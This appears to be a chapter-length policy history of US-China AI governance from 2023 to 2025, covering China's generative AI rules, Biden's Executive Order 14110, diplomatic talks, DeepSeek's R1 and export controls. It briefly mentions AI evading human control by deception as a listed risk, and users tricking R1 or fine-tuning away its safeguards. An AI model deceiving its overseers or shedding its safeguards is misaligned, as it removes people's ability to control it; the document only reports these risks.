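The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out. Some of the rules were nearly impossible to follow. The draft required everything a model generates to be "true and accurate" (Huang, Toner and colleagues, *Translation*, 2023), although language models regularly make things up. It also required companies to ensure the accuracy of their training data, much of which comes from the open internet.

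Chinese companies objected, and the CAC made many concessions. Sun and Zeng's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* links several of the changes to comments from companies such as Baidu, SenseTime and Megvii, and from research institutes close to the government. The law firm Zhong Lun's *Comparative Analysis of China's New Generative AI Regulations* attributes the end of the "true and accurate" rule to criticism of the draft. The CAC issued the final version in July with six other agencies, including the ministries for industry and science, which are responsible for promoting AI as well as regulating it. The rules took effect on 15 August 2023.

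| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research and development as well as public services | Only services to the public in mainland China |
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Security assessment | Before any public service starts | Only for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people |
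| Forbidden output | Providers retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Providers remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no fixed deadline |
| Users' identity | Providers must collect real names | No separate rule |
| Penalties where other laws set none | Up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), or suspension | Warnings, orders to correct, or suspension |

The remaining requirements were still demanding. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require chatbots to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibit content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Providers must also work to prevent discrimination, protect personal data, label generated images and video, and explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors. They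 are responsible for online content as its "producers", though Sun and Zeng find it unclear how far this liability goes, because users write the prompts. Eleven companies had completed their filings and received approval by early September 2023, so the process did not stop Chinese chatbots from reaching the market.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". In the 2023 rules it mostly refers to the security of the state and social order, along with privacy and consumer protection. The rules do not mention biological weapons or loss of human control. Emmie Hine, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, sees the same priority throughout Chinese AI regulation, which tries to combine economic growth with social stability. The competition with the United States also influenced the final version, in which regulators added a call for independent innovation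 in chips and encouraged developers to use "safe and reliable" ones. They also gave the CAC a way to have foreign services blocked; sellers on the shopping site Taobao had been offering ChatGPT logins.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi took a broader line abroad, announcing the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. BIS had announced its second round of chip controls the day before. The timing was probably a coincidence, but the initiative was clearly a reply to the controls in general. *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) claims "equal rights to develop and use AI" for all countries, whatever their size or political system. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct others, and the disruption of supply chains through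 "unilateral coercive measures".

The initiative covers safety more broadly than China's domestic rules do. It asks developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and asks governments to test systems according to their level of risk and keep the technology away from terrorists. It says major countries should be "prudent and responsible" with military AI. China also supported discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. Working through the UN suited Beijing, since developing countries have a majority there and the United States has less influence than it does among its allies. An American official worried about AI could have signed most of these proposals, though not the passages on trade.

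### Executive Order 14110 and the threshold of 10^26 operations

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order instructs federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it, as Trump did on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covers a great deal, from discrimination and workers' rights to the labelling of AI-generated content. Its most original part concerns "dual-use foundation models", which Biden's officials defined as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. They gave three examples of such tasks:

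- making it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, against a wide range of targets
- evading human control by deception.

Companies developing such models had to tell the government their training plans, who held the model's weights and how the weights were protected. They also had to share the results of "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies did not need permission to train or release a model.

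Nobody can measure a model's dangerous abilities before it exists, so the officials used computing power as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department set a better standard, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second.

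At that speed a cluster would need a million seconds, or between 11 and 12 days, to reach the model threshold:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds

Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10^15 dense 16-bit operations a second, so such a cluster would contain roughly 100,000 of them. Training takes longer in practice than that speed implies.

The White House set the threshold above every model known at the time. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model trained at the scale of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the first to pass 10^26 was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in February 2025, a month after Trump cancelled the order. Companies also had to report training that was planned or under way, so the government may well have heard about some of these models earlier.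 The larger weakness is that such a threshold goes out of date, because better methods produce the same ability with less computing power, and a developer who distils a stronger model may need very little.

The American and Chinese rules therefore applied to different companies. Under the 2023 rules, a Chinese company could train a model of any size for its own research without reporting it, but it needed a security assessment before opening even a modest chatbot to the public if the chatbot could influence opinion. An American company could release the same chatbot without notifying the government, but had to tell the Commerce Department about a very large training run even if it never released the model. The two systems could still converge. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026), Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University considers China's review of content before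 release "easily adaptable" to other kinds of AI risk.

Biden's order also took China into account. It committed the government to promoting safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". But it told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that might help in cyber attacks. A Chinese developer renting American chips was an obvious example.

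### Bletchley Park and Woodside, November 2023

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 and invited China, which sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology. A photograph in Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023) shows Wu speaking while Gina Raimondo, the U.S. commerce secretary in charge of the chip controls, listens. Wu offered more cooperation on an international "governance framework", according to the South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023).

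China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and named cybersecurity, biotechnology and loss of control as concerns. This view of the risks was much closer to the American idea of safety than to the CAC's. But the signatories promised only to build a shared understanding of the risks and to adopt policies suited to their "national circumstances", so neither China nor the United States had to change its rules.

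At the summit, governments backed a scientific report led by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. A smaller group of countries also agreed with leading companies on government-led testing of new models before release, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). China took part in the discussion of risks but did not join the testing agreement, and none of the seven companies that published their safety policies for the summit was Chinese.

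Two weeks later, on 15 November, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, for the first time in a year. According to the White House's official summary, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders affirmed the need to address "the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks. The summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), also records the agreement to hold talks but does not mention risk. It lists AI with climate change as a new area of common interest and reports that Biden offered to strengthen cooperation on AI.

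The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, called the result a "modest deliverable" and noted that neither the form nor the substance of the talks was clear. Xi had also complained about export controls on chips, and Biden had said that he would keep preventing the use of American technology against American security.

### Geneva, May 2024, and why there was no second round

The talks took six months to arrange and were held on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the White House's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led an American team that also included the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, a diplomat who handled overall relations with the United States as head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which included the CAC and officials for science, industry and economic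 planning. Neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants, which left little room to settle anything about military AI.

Before the meeting, American officials said they would explain their voluntary agreements with AI companies and their safety tests, according to PBS's *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence*. Afterwards, the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) described the discussion as "candid and constructive" and reported that the Americans raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", but gave no examples. According to the Chinese readout, translated in full by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, Beijing called for the UN to take the leading role in AI governance and took "a stern stance" on American restrictions. The two sides agreed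 that AI brings both opportunities and risks, but neither announced a date for another meeting.

The dispute over chip export controls probably did the most damage to the talks. Chinese officials saw the controls as part of the discussion, because a country that cannot buy the chips has little influence over how AI develops. American officials, including Chhabra, who had helped design the controls, treated them as a separate matter of national security and would not negotiate over them. The Chinese delegation could therefore expect no relief, and the Americans had little else to offer.

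By October 2023, BIS was justifying the export controls by what frontier models might do in war, so a Chinese official who agreed in detail that such models were dangerous would have strengthened the American case for denying China the means to build them. The two sides also disagreed about who should take part in talks on AI. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) notes that a leading role for the UN could sideline the United States.

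When Jake Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, the Chinese foreign ministry still spoke of holding a second round of talks at an appropriate time. But the American election was ten weeks away, and the two governments had not set a date when Biden left office.

Commentators disagree about how bad the outcome of the Geneva talks was. Geopolitechs described it as "very limited consensus, no agreement or material outcome". Hine attributes much of the difficulty to U.S. officials, who keep describing AI governance as a contest between good and bad systems, but she also thinks the wider disputes are too entrenched for the two countries to govern AI together. MacCarthy wants any new dialogue to begin with an exchange of information about risks and how to assess them, with no expectation of an agreement. The Geneva talks did roughly that for a day, and the failure was that the officials did not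 meet again when they had only begun to explain their own rules to each other.

### Two resolutions at the United Nations

American and Chinese diplomats made more progress at the United Nations in New York, where they did not have to discuss chips. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, which covered only non-military AI and had more than 120 co-sponsors, including China. On 1 July it adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by the United States, on helping developing countries build up their AI skills and infrastructure. Both passed without a vote.

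The American resolution was mostly about making AI systems trustworthy, and the Chinese one was mostly about who gets access to them. China's diplomats also included a call for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment, a milder version of the complaint in Xi's initiative. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so supporting the other side's text required little of either government. Still, the two governments publicly endorsed each other's agenda two months before Geneva and again seven weeks after it, which suggests that the talks did not break down over the general idea of cooperation.

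### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time during Biden's presidency on 16 November 2024, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) has almost the same sentence, and Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) specifies that humans "instead of AI" should have that control.

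Only the White House added that the leaders had stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's omission is odd, because Beijing had used nearly the same words in its own initiative a year earlier. Perhaps it did not want to repeat them in a bilateral setting, where they might prompt questions about particular weapons.

Nover (2024), in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, called the statement a big victory for Biden and noted that the two powers had never agreed on this before. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had called for such a promise from China in 2021, and the United States had adopted the principle for its own forces in 2022. The agreement is an achievement, but a narrow one, because the leaders did not say what human control requires. If an AI system read radar data and advised a president to launch within minutes,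 the decision would still formally rest with a person. The leaders also set up no way to verify compliance, and each government published the promise in its own readout instead of signing a joint text.

Xi used the same meeting to attack the chip controls, which Biden's officials often described as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies. Xi told Biden that "small yard, high fences" was not what a major country should pursue, New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported. In early December, just over two weeks later, BIS cut off China's access to high-bandwidth memory. The two governments did not prepare another dialogue on AI until 2026.

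## DeepSeek's R1 model and the reaction in both capitals, January 2025

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office and cancelled Biden's order on AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download. On several tests it roughly matched o1, OpenAI's best-known reasoning model. A week later, American technology shares fell sharply, and people in Washington were arguing about whether the chip controls had failed.

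Liang Wenfeng, who had made his money with the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou. According to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, the introduction to a translated interview with him, High-Flyer paid for all the work and DeepSeek had no plans to raise outside money. Liang concentrated on basic technology rather than products, promised to publish all his models, and charged so little for access that he set off a price war in China.

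### V3, the base model

R1 is a further-trained version of V3, a general-purpose model that DeepSeek had released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token (a word or part of a word). It is a "mixture of experts", a network divided into many smaller ones, and a routing step selects a few of these for each token. Developers had used this design before, but DeepSeek took it further than most.

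DeepSeek's engineers saved computing power in other ways too. They did much of the training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit, which saved memory and time. They also arranged the work so that chips exchanged data while calculating something else and spent little time waiting. This overlap mattered because they trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, which has a slowed interconnect.

### How DeepSeek trained R1 to reason

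Developers usually teach a model to solve problems by showing it solutions that people have written. DeepSeek first tried to do without them, using reinforcement learning, a kind of automated trial and error. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, describes an experimental version called R1-Zero, which went through 10,400 rounds of the following procedure:

1. The software gives the model 32 questions with answers that a computer can check, such as maths problems with a single solution or programming tasks with tests.
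2. The model generates 16 attempts at each question, writing out its reasoning before its answer.
3. A checker rewards each attempt for a correct answer and for the right layout. It ignores how the model arrived at the answer.
4. The software compares each attempt with the other 15 and adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely.

The comparison in the fourth step uses a simple formula, in which r is the reward for one attempt:

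advantage = (r − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If four of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1 point each, while the others earn nothing, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs questions the model can already solve some of the time, which is one reason DeepSeek needed a strong base model.

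The results were striking. On a 2024 American maths competition for school pupils, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times more common, although nobody had given it examples of checking its own work. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that the base model already had much of this ability and that reinforcement learning had brought it out. They also acknowledged that V3's training text contained a lot of worked reasoning, including answers written by OpenAI's models that other people had posted on the web. (OpenAI soon accused DeepSeek of copying its models deliberately, a dispute that became a matter of government policy in 2026.)

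R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand worked examples at the start of training, a reward for keeping to one language, and further training for helpfulness and safety. The figures below, all from DeepSeek, compare R1 with V3 and o1.

| Test | What it measures | V3 | R1 | OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | School competition maths (%) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
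| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science questions (%) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming (rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software (%) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages (%) | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions (%) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 roughly matched o1 in maths and competitive programming, but was somewhat behind in science and code editing and far behind in factual knowledge. Small differences mean little, because DeepSeek could not easily use o1 from mainland China and took its scores from official reports. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and announced a stronger successor in December, so DeepSeek had caught up with a product that was a few months old. This was still much faster than most Americans had expected.

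DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. DeepSeek also let users read the model's reasoning, while OpenAI hid the reasoning of its own models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suspected that this difference was one of the main reasons R1 attracted so much attention.

R1's open release carried safety risks. DeepSeek's researchers rated the model's built-in safety as moderate and warned that users could trick it into giving dangerous instructions or remove its safeguards by further training. In DeepSeek's own app, a second layer of software looks for suspicious keywords and has V3 review the conversations it flags. People who download the weights would have to build this layer themselves.

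### The $5.6 million figure

The most famous number in the affair comes from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company's paper on the base model. DeepSeek counted the hours its H800 chips had worked and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

| Stage of training V3 | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
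| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's reported chip-hours are consistent with the size of its cluster. With 2,048 chips, 2,664,000 chip-hours of pre-training take 1,301 hours, or 54 days, and the company reported "less than two months". *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas for training compute to estimate about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's 2.8 million. This is fairly good evidence that DeepSeek reported its figure honestly, though nobody outside the company can confirm how much text it used to train the model.

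The trouble was what people took the number to mean. It is the notional rent for one successful training run. DeepSeek's paper excluded earlier research and test runs on the model's design, methods and data. The calculation also leaves out:

- the price of buying the chips and building a data centre around them
- salaries
- the cost of running the model for users
- the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1.

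*DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, put the total cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them. High-Flyer used the same machines for trading, so not all of this was spending on AI. Even so, the company's investment in equipment was hundreds of times the figure in the headlines.

DeepSeek gave a training cost for R1 itself in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper. Reinforcement learning and preparing the examples took 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 rate. This is in addition to the roughly $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek also disclosed that it had used A100 chips for preliminary experiments with a smaller model, which the $294,000 does not include.

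Journalists compared the cost of DeepSeek's final run with what OpenAI had reportedly spent on developing o1. Amodei offered a better comparison in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in the last week of January. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was older than V3 and in his view still better, had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, V3 was about five times cheaper. Amodei estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was already falling about fourfold each year. Because V3 was somewhat weaker than year-old American models, he estimated that it had to be about eight times cheaper than them just to keep up with the trend. He runs a competitor and the fourfold rate is his own guess, but he argues persuasively that V3 was very good engineering and that the surprise was a Chinese company doing it first.

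### The market fall of 27 January

DeepSeek had published the cost of V3 a month earlier and released R1 a week earlier, but investors reacted only after its free app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's download chart. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by $589 billion, the largest one-day loss by any company in American history. Nvidia also held the previous record, about $279 billion, according to The Edge Singapore. The selling spread to companies that made chipmaking machines, generated electricity or owned land for data centres (McKenna, 2025, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*).

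Investors feared that if a good model could be trained for only $6 million, AI companies would need far fewer chips. Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's shares baffling, because companies that find a cheaper way to train usually spend the savings on training better models. So far he has been right. In April 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion that year (Chan, 2026).

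Trump told House Republicans in Florida that evening that DeepSeek's release should be "a wake-up call for our industries" to concentrate on "competing to win". He added that cheaper AI could be "very much a positive development", according to The Hill's *Trump*. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and ally of Trump, had already called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that shocked Americans into spending heavily on science and space. Both men treated R1 as part of a contest between nations, although a hedge fund had financed it.

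### Three lessons in Washington

Amodei wanted tighter export controls. He expected AI that surpasses almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. If China could get them, he argued, the world would have two AI powers, and China might pull ahead militarily because it could direct more of its talent and industry to the armed forces. If it could not, the United States and its allies might gain a lasting lead. He therefore wanted to ban sales of the H20 to China as well. Within days, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the leading Republican and Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the White House to consider the same step. The administration restricted the H20 in April 2025, but only until the summer.

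David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, saw R1 as a reason to loosen regulation. He argued that it proved Trump right to cancel Biden's order, which Sacks said had held back American companies while China imposed nothing similar. Trump made the same connection in his Florida speech, according to The Daily Wire's *‘Should Be A Wake-Up Call’*. But Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, noted that China had adopted extensive rules for AI companies.

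Sacks's argument has another weakness, which is that the order's reporting duty would not have applied to a model like V3. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* puts V3's training at about 2.9 × 10^24 operations:

10^26 ÷ (2.9 × 10^24) ≈ 34

Lighter regulation does not explain DeepSeek's success. An American company could have used 34 times as much computing power as DeepSeek did before it had to report anything, while DeepSeek was subject to China's 2023 rules for public chatbots.

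The third lesson was that Americans should publish more of their own models. Andreessen called R1, as an open-source model, "a profound gift to the world". His firm invests in start-ups, which benefit when good models are free. Itamar Friedman, the head of the Israeli software company Qodo, told Meyer that open models could be as good as closed ones and advised the Trump administration to invest in smaller companies and universities. Sam Altman wrote at the end of January that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history on this question, but that not all of his colleagues agreed. OpenAI released open-weight models that August.

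These proposals can conflict, because open release gives Chinese developers the results of American research for free, which partly defeats the purpose of denying them chips. Most of the people involved already held their views before R1 came out. Amodei had called for stronger controls a few weeks earlier, and Trump had promised during his campaign to cancel Biden's order.

### The reaction in Beijing

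Chinese leaders noticed Liang before investors did. Business Recorder's *Who is Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek* reported that he was one of nine people who spoke at a closed-door symposium with Premier Li Qiang on 20 January. On 17 February, Xi Jinping met the heads of private companies in Beijing, the first such meeting since 2018. Liang attended, along with Ren Zhengfei of Huawei and Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who had largely disappeared from public life after regulators stopped the stock-market listing of his finance company in 2020. Xi encouraged the entrepreneurs and promised them fairer treatment. The meeting was partly about reviving a weak economy, but DeepSeek had given Xi a good example of what private companies could do for the country.

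Within weeks, Chinese local governments and state-owned firms also announced that they had installed R1 on their own servers. Because the weights were public, they could use the model without sending documents to an outside company. In February the Futian district of Shenzhen introduced 70 "AI civil servants" built on DeepSeek's models to help with paperwork.

At the end of February 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that they might reveal confidential information, or that American authorities might detain them and use them as a bargaining chip, as Canada had detained a Huawei executive in 2018 at Washington's request. Liang had reportedly turned down an invitation to the international AI summit in Paris that month. China's government, which presented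 itself abroad as a champion of open technology, was starting to treat its best researchers as strategic assets, much as Aschenbrenner had wanted the United States to treat AI secrets.

The neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo was among those in China who reacted with more restraint. In an interview translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, he described R1 as development "from 1 to 100" at unprecedented speed rather than an original breakthrough that takes a field "from 0 to 1", and thought that such rapid development might matter more. His description suits a country that wants to use AI widely more than one that needs to be the first to invent its next stage.

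### Did R1 prove the chip controls useless?

The best-known version of this argument is Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary published two days after the crash. It argues that the controls might be speeding China up, because scarcity forced Chinese engineers to use computing power efficiently while American companies could buy more. It adds that once China makes its own advanced chips, it will also have the more efficient methods.

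This argument has some merit. V3's designers worked hard to keep chips busy despite slow connections between them, which were a direct result of American policy. But every AI company gains from efficiency, including those with plenty of chips, and DeepSeek published its methods. If an American company with ten times as many chips as DeepSeek adopts a technique that doubles what each chip can do, it still has ten times DeepSeek's effective computing power.

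DeepSeek was also not very short of chips at the time. SemiAnalysis estimated that it had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with many H20s on order. The legal position of each type differs:

| Chip | Legal to sell to China | Role at DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Until October 2022 | Early experiments for R1 |
| H800 | Until October 2023 | Training of V3 and R1 |
| H100 | Never | About 10,000, by SemiAnalysis' estimate |
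| H20 | Yes, in January 2025 | On order |

DeepSeek says it used Nvidia's H800 chips for V3 and R1, which BIS had allowed Nvidia to sell to China for a year. R1 is therefore strong evidence that the 2022 rule had a serious loophole, which BIS had already closed. It is much weaker evidence about the stricter 2023 rules, because DeepSeek could still use the H800s it had. If DeepSeek did have H100s, it probably got them from smugglers or rented them abroad. Nvidia said DeepSeek had fully complied with the controls.

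Amodei guessed that the largest American companies had only two or three times as many chips as DeepSeek. He concluded that the controls had not been the main cause of its inventiveness, but that they still mattered because it is much easier to hide a billion dollars' worth of chips than a hundred billion dollars' worth. The first conclusion is awkward for both sides, because if the controls barely constrained DeepSeek, they could neither have held it back much nor forced it to innovate. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at CSET, told Meyer that the controls had so far reduced China's training capacity by only 10–15% and would need another year or two to take full effect.

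In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. He later told potential investors that the "biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources" and attributed the whole difference in talent, models and applications to computing power, according to minutes seen by Yicai Global (*DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*). DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes, and Liang had reason to stress the shortage because he was asking investors for money to buy chips. But he had made a similar complaint before he needed their money.

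R1 showed that chip controls alone would not keep Chinese models generations behind. Chan's April 2026 testimony gives a reasonable estimate of their effect. He thinks they slowed Chinese AI in the near term, but that Chinese developers kept close through efficient methods, smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation. He also thinks the controls may speed up China's chip industry in the longer run. On this view, the controls give the United States time, and their value depends on how it uses that time.

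### Chinese open models since R1

By September 2025, R1 was the most popular open-weight model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, with 10.9 million downloads. By the time DeepSeek released a major successor in April 2026, it was one of several strong Chinese developers. Alibaba's Qwen models had reached about 700 million downloads by January 2026, ahead of Meta's Llama, according to DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026* (2026). Other developers had used them to build more than 180,000 variants. According to Chan, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads, and Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen for customer service.

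Downloads are an imperfect measure, because one company or automated system can download the same model thousands of times, and downloads bring in no money. American companies, which mostly sell access to closed models, earn far more. Jin and colleagues find that Chinese and American scientists mention Chinese open models at similar rates. They also find that researchers at American companies mention these models in their papers, but that American patents hardly ever do. The companies may use the models but prefer not to say so in a legal document.

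China leads in open models but not in the most capable ones. In April 2026 Chan put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind the American frontier, and estimates of the gap later that year vary widely. Cai, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, accepts that Chinese models still trail, but argues that more American pressure would shift the competition from catching up with closed American models to building the open models that the rest of the world uses. He argues that Washington fears this outcome most.

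## America's AI Action Plan and the use of China as an argument against regulation

In July 2025 Donald Trump's administration published its AI strategy, America's AI Action Plan. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, had wanted the largest possible lead in the technology itself. Trump's officials still wanted to beat China, but to them winning meant getting as much of the world as possible to use American chips, models and software. They also argued that regulating AI companies would help China, as the companies had been telling Washington for years.

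### From Biden's order to Trump's plan

On 23 January 2025, three days after he revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110, Trump signed Executive Order 14179. The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the official text, sets a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump gave his advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to write an action plan. Meanwhile, they had to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order, and the agencies had to suspend, revise or withdraw any that hindered the new policy.

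The order is under two pages long and mentions neither China nor a race. In it, Trump focuses on a domestic concern, saying that AI systems should be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

Vice President JD Vance presented the policy abroad on 11 February at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley Park meeting. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He promised to keep American AI the "gold standard" worldwide, avoid excessive regulation, keep AI free of ideological bias and use it to create jobs for American workers (Vance, 2025, transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He said the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories.

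Vance also warned other governments about authoritarian regimes that export cheap, subsidised technology, such as security cameras and 5G equipment. He said that partnering with them meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He did not name China, but his examples fit Chinese companies such as Hikvision and Huawei. More than 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration on responsible AI, while the United States and Britain declined, according to PBS News' *Vance rails against excessive regulation at Paris AI summit*. China, the United States and Britain had all signed the Bletchley Declaration fifteen months earlier.

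Vance also said in the speech that when a huge company asks for safety rules, politicians should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. The question is fair, and it fits 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested to a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. It fits 2025 less well, because within weeks of the speech OpenAI and Google were asking the administration to shield them from state regulation.

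### The three pillars of the Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, with an introduction signed by Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, the three advisers responsible. They begin by declaring that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. They write that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

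Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio compare the contest to the space race. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had rejected that comparison in 2021, and I think the commission was right, because the space race had a finish line that everyone could see. They do not say how to measure an ecosystem, or when a country would have won. They never mention general AI or superintelligence, although eight months earlier a commission advising Congress had wanted a Manhattan Project to reach general AI first.

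The recommendations fall into three "pillars". AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text of all of them in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

| Pillar | Main recommendations | Where China comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Find and repeal federal rules that hinder AI; limit federal AI money for states with burdensome rules; support open-weight models; speed up adoption in business, government and the armed forces | Officials test Chinese models for censorship and party talking points, and compare how fast rivals' armed forces and spy agencies adopt AI |
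| Infrastructure | Faster permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants; federal land to build on; a bigger electricity grid; training for electricians and technicians | American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has expanded its grid; data centres must exclude adversaries' technology |
| Diplomacy and security | Export complete packages of American AI; enforce export controls better; test frontier models for cyber and weapons risks; screen orders for synthetic DNA | Counter Chinese influence in the United Nations and standards bodies; check the location of advanced chips; control parts for chipmaking machines |

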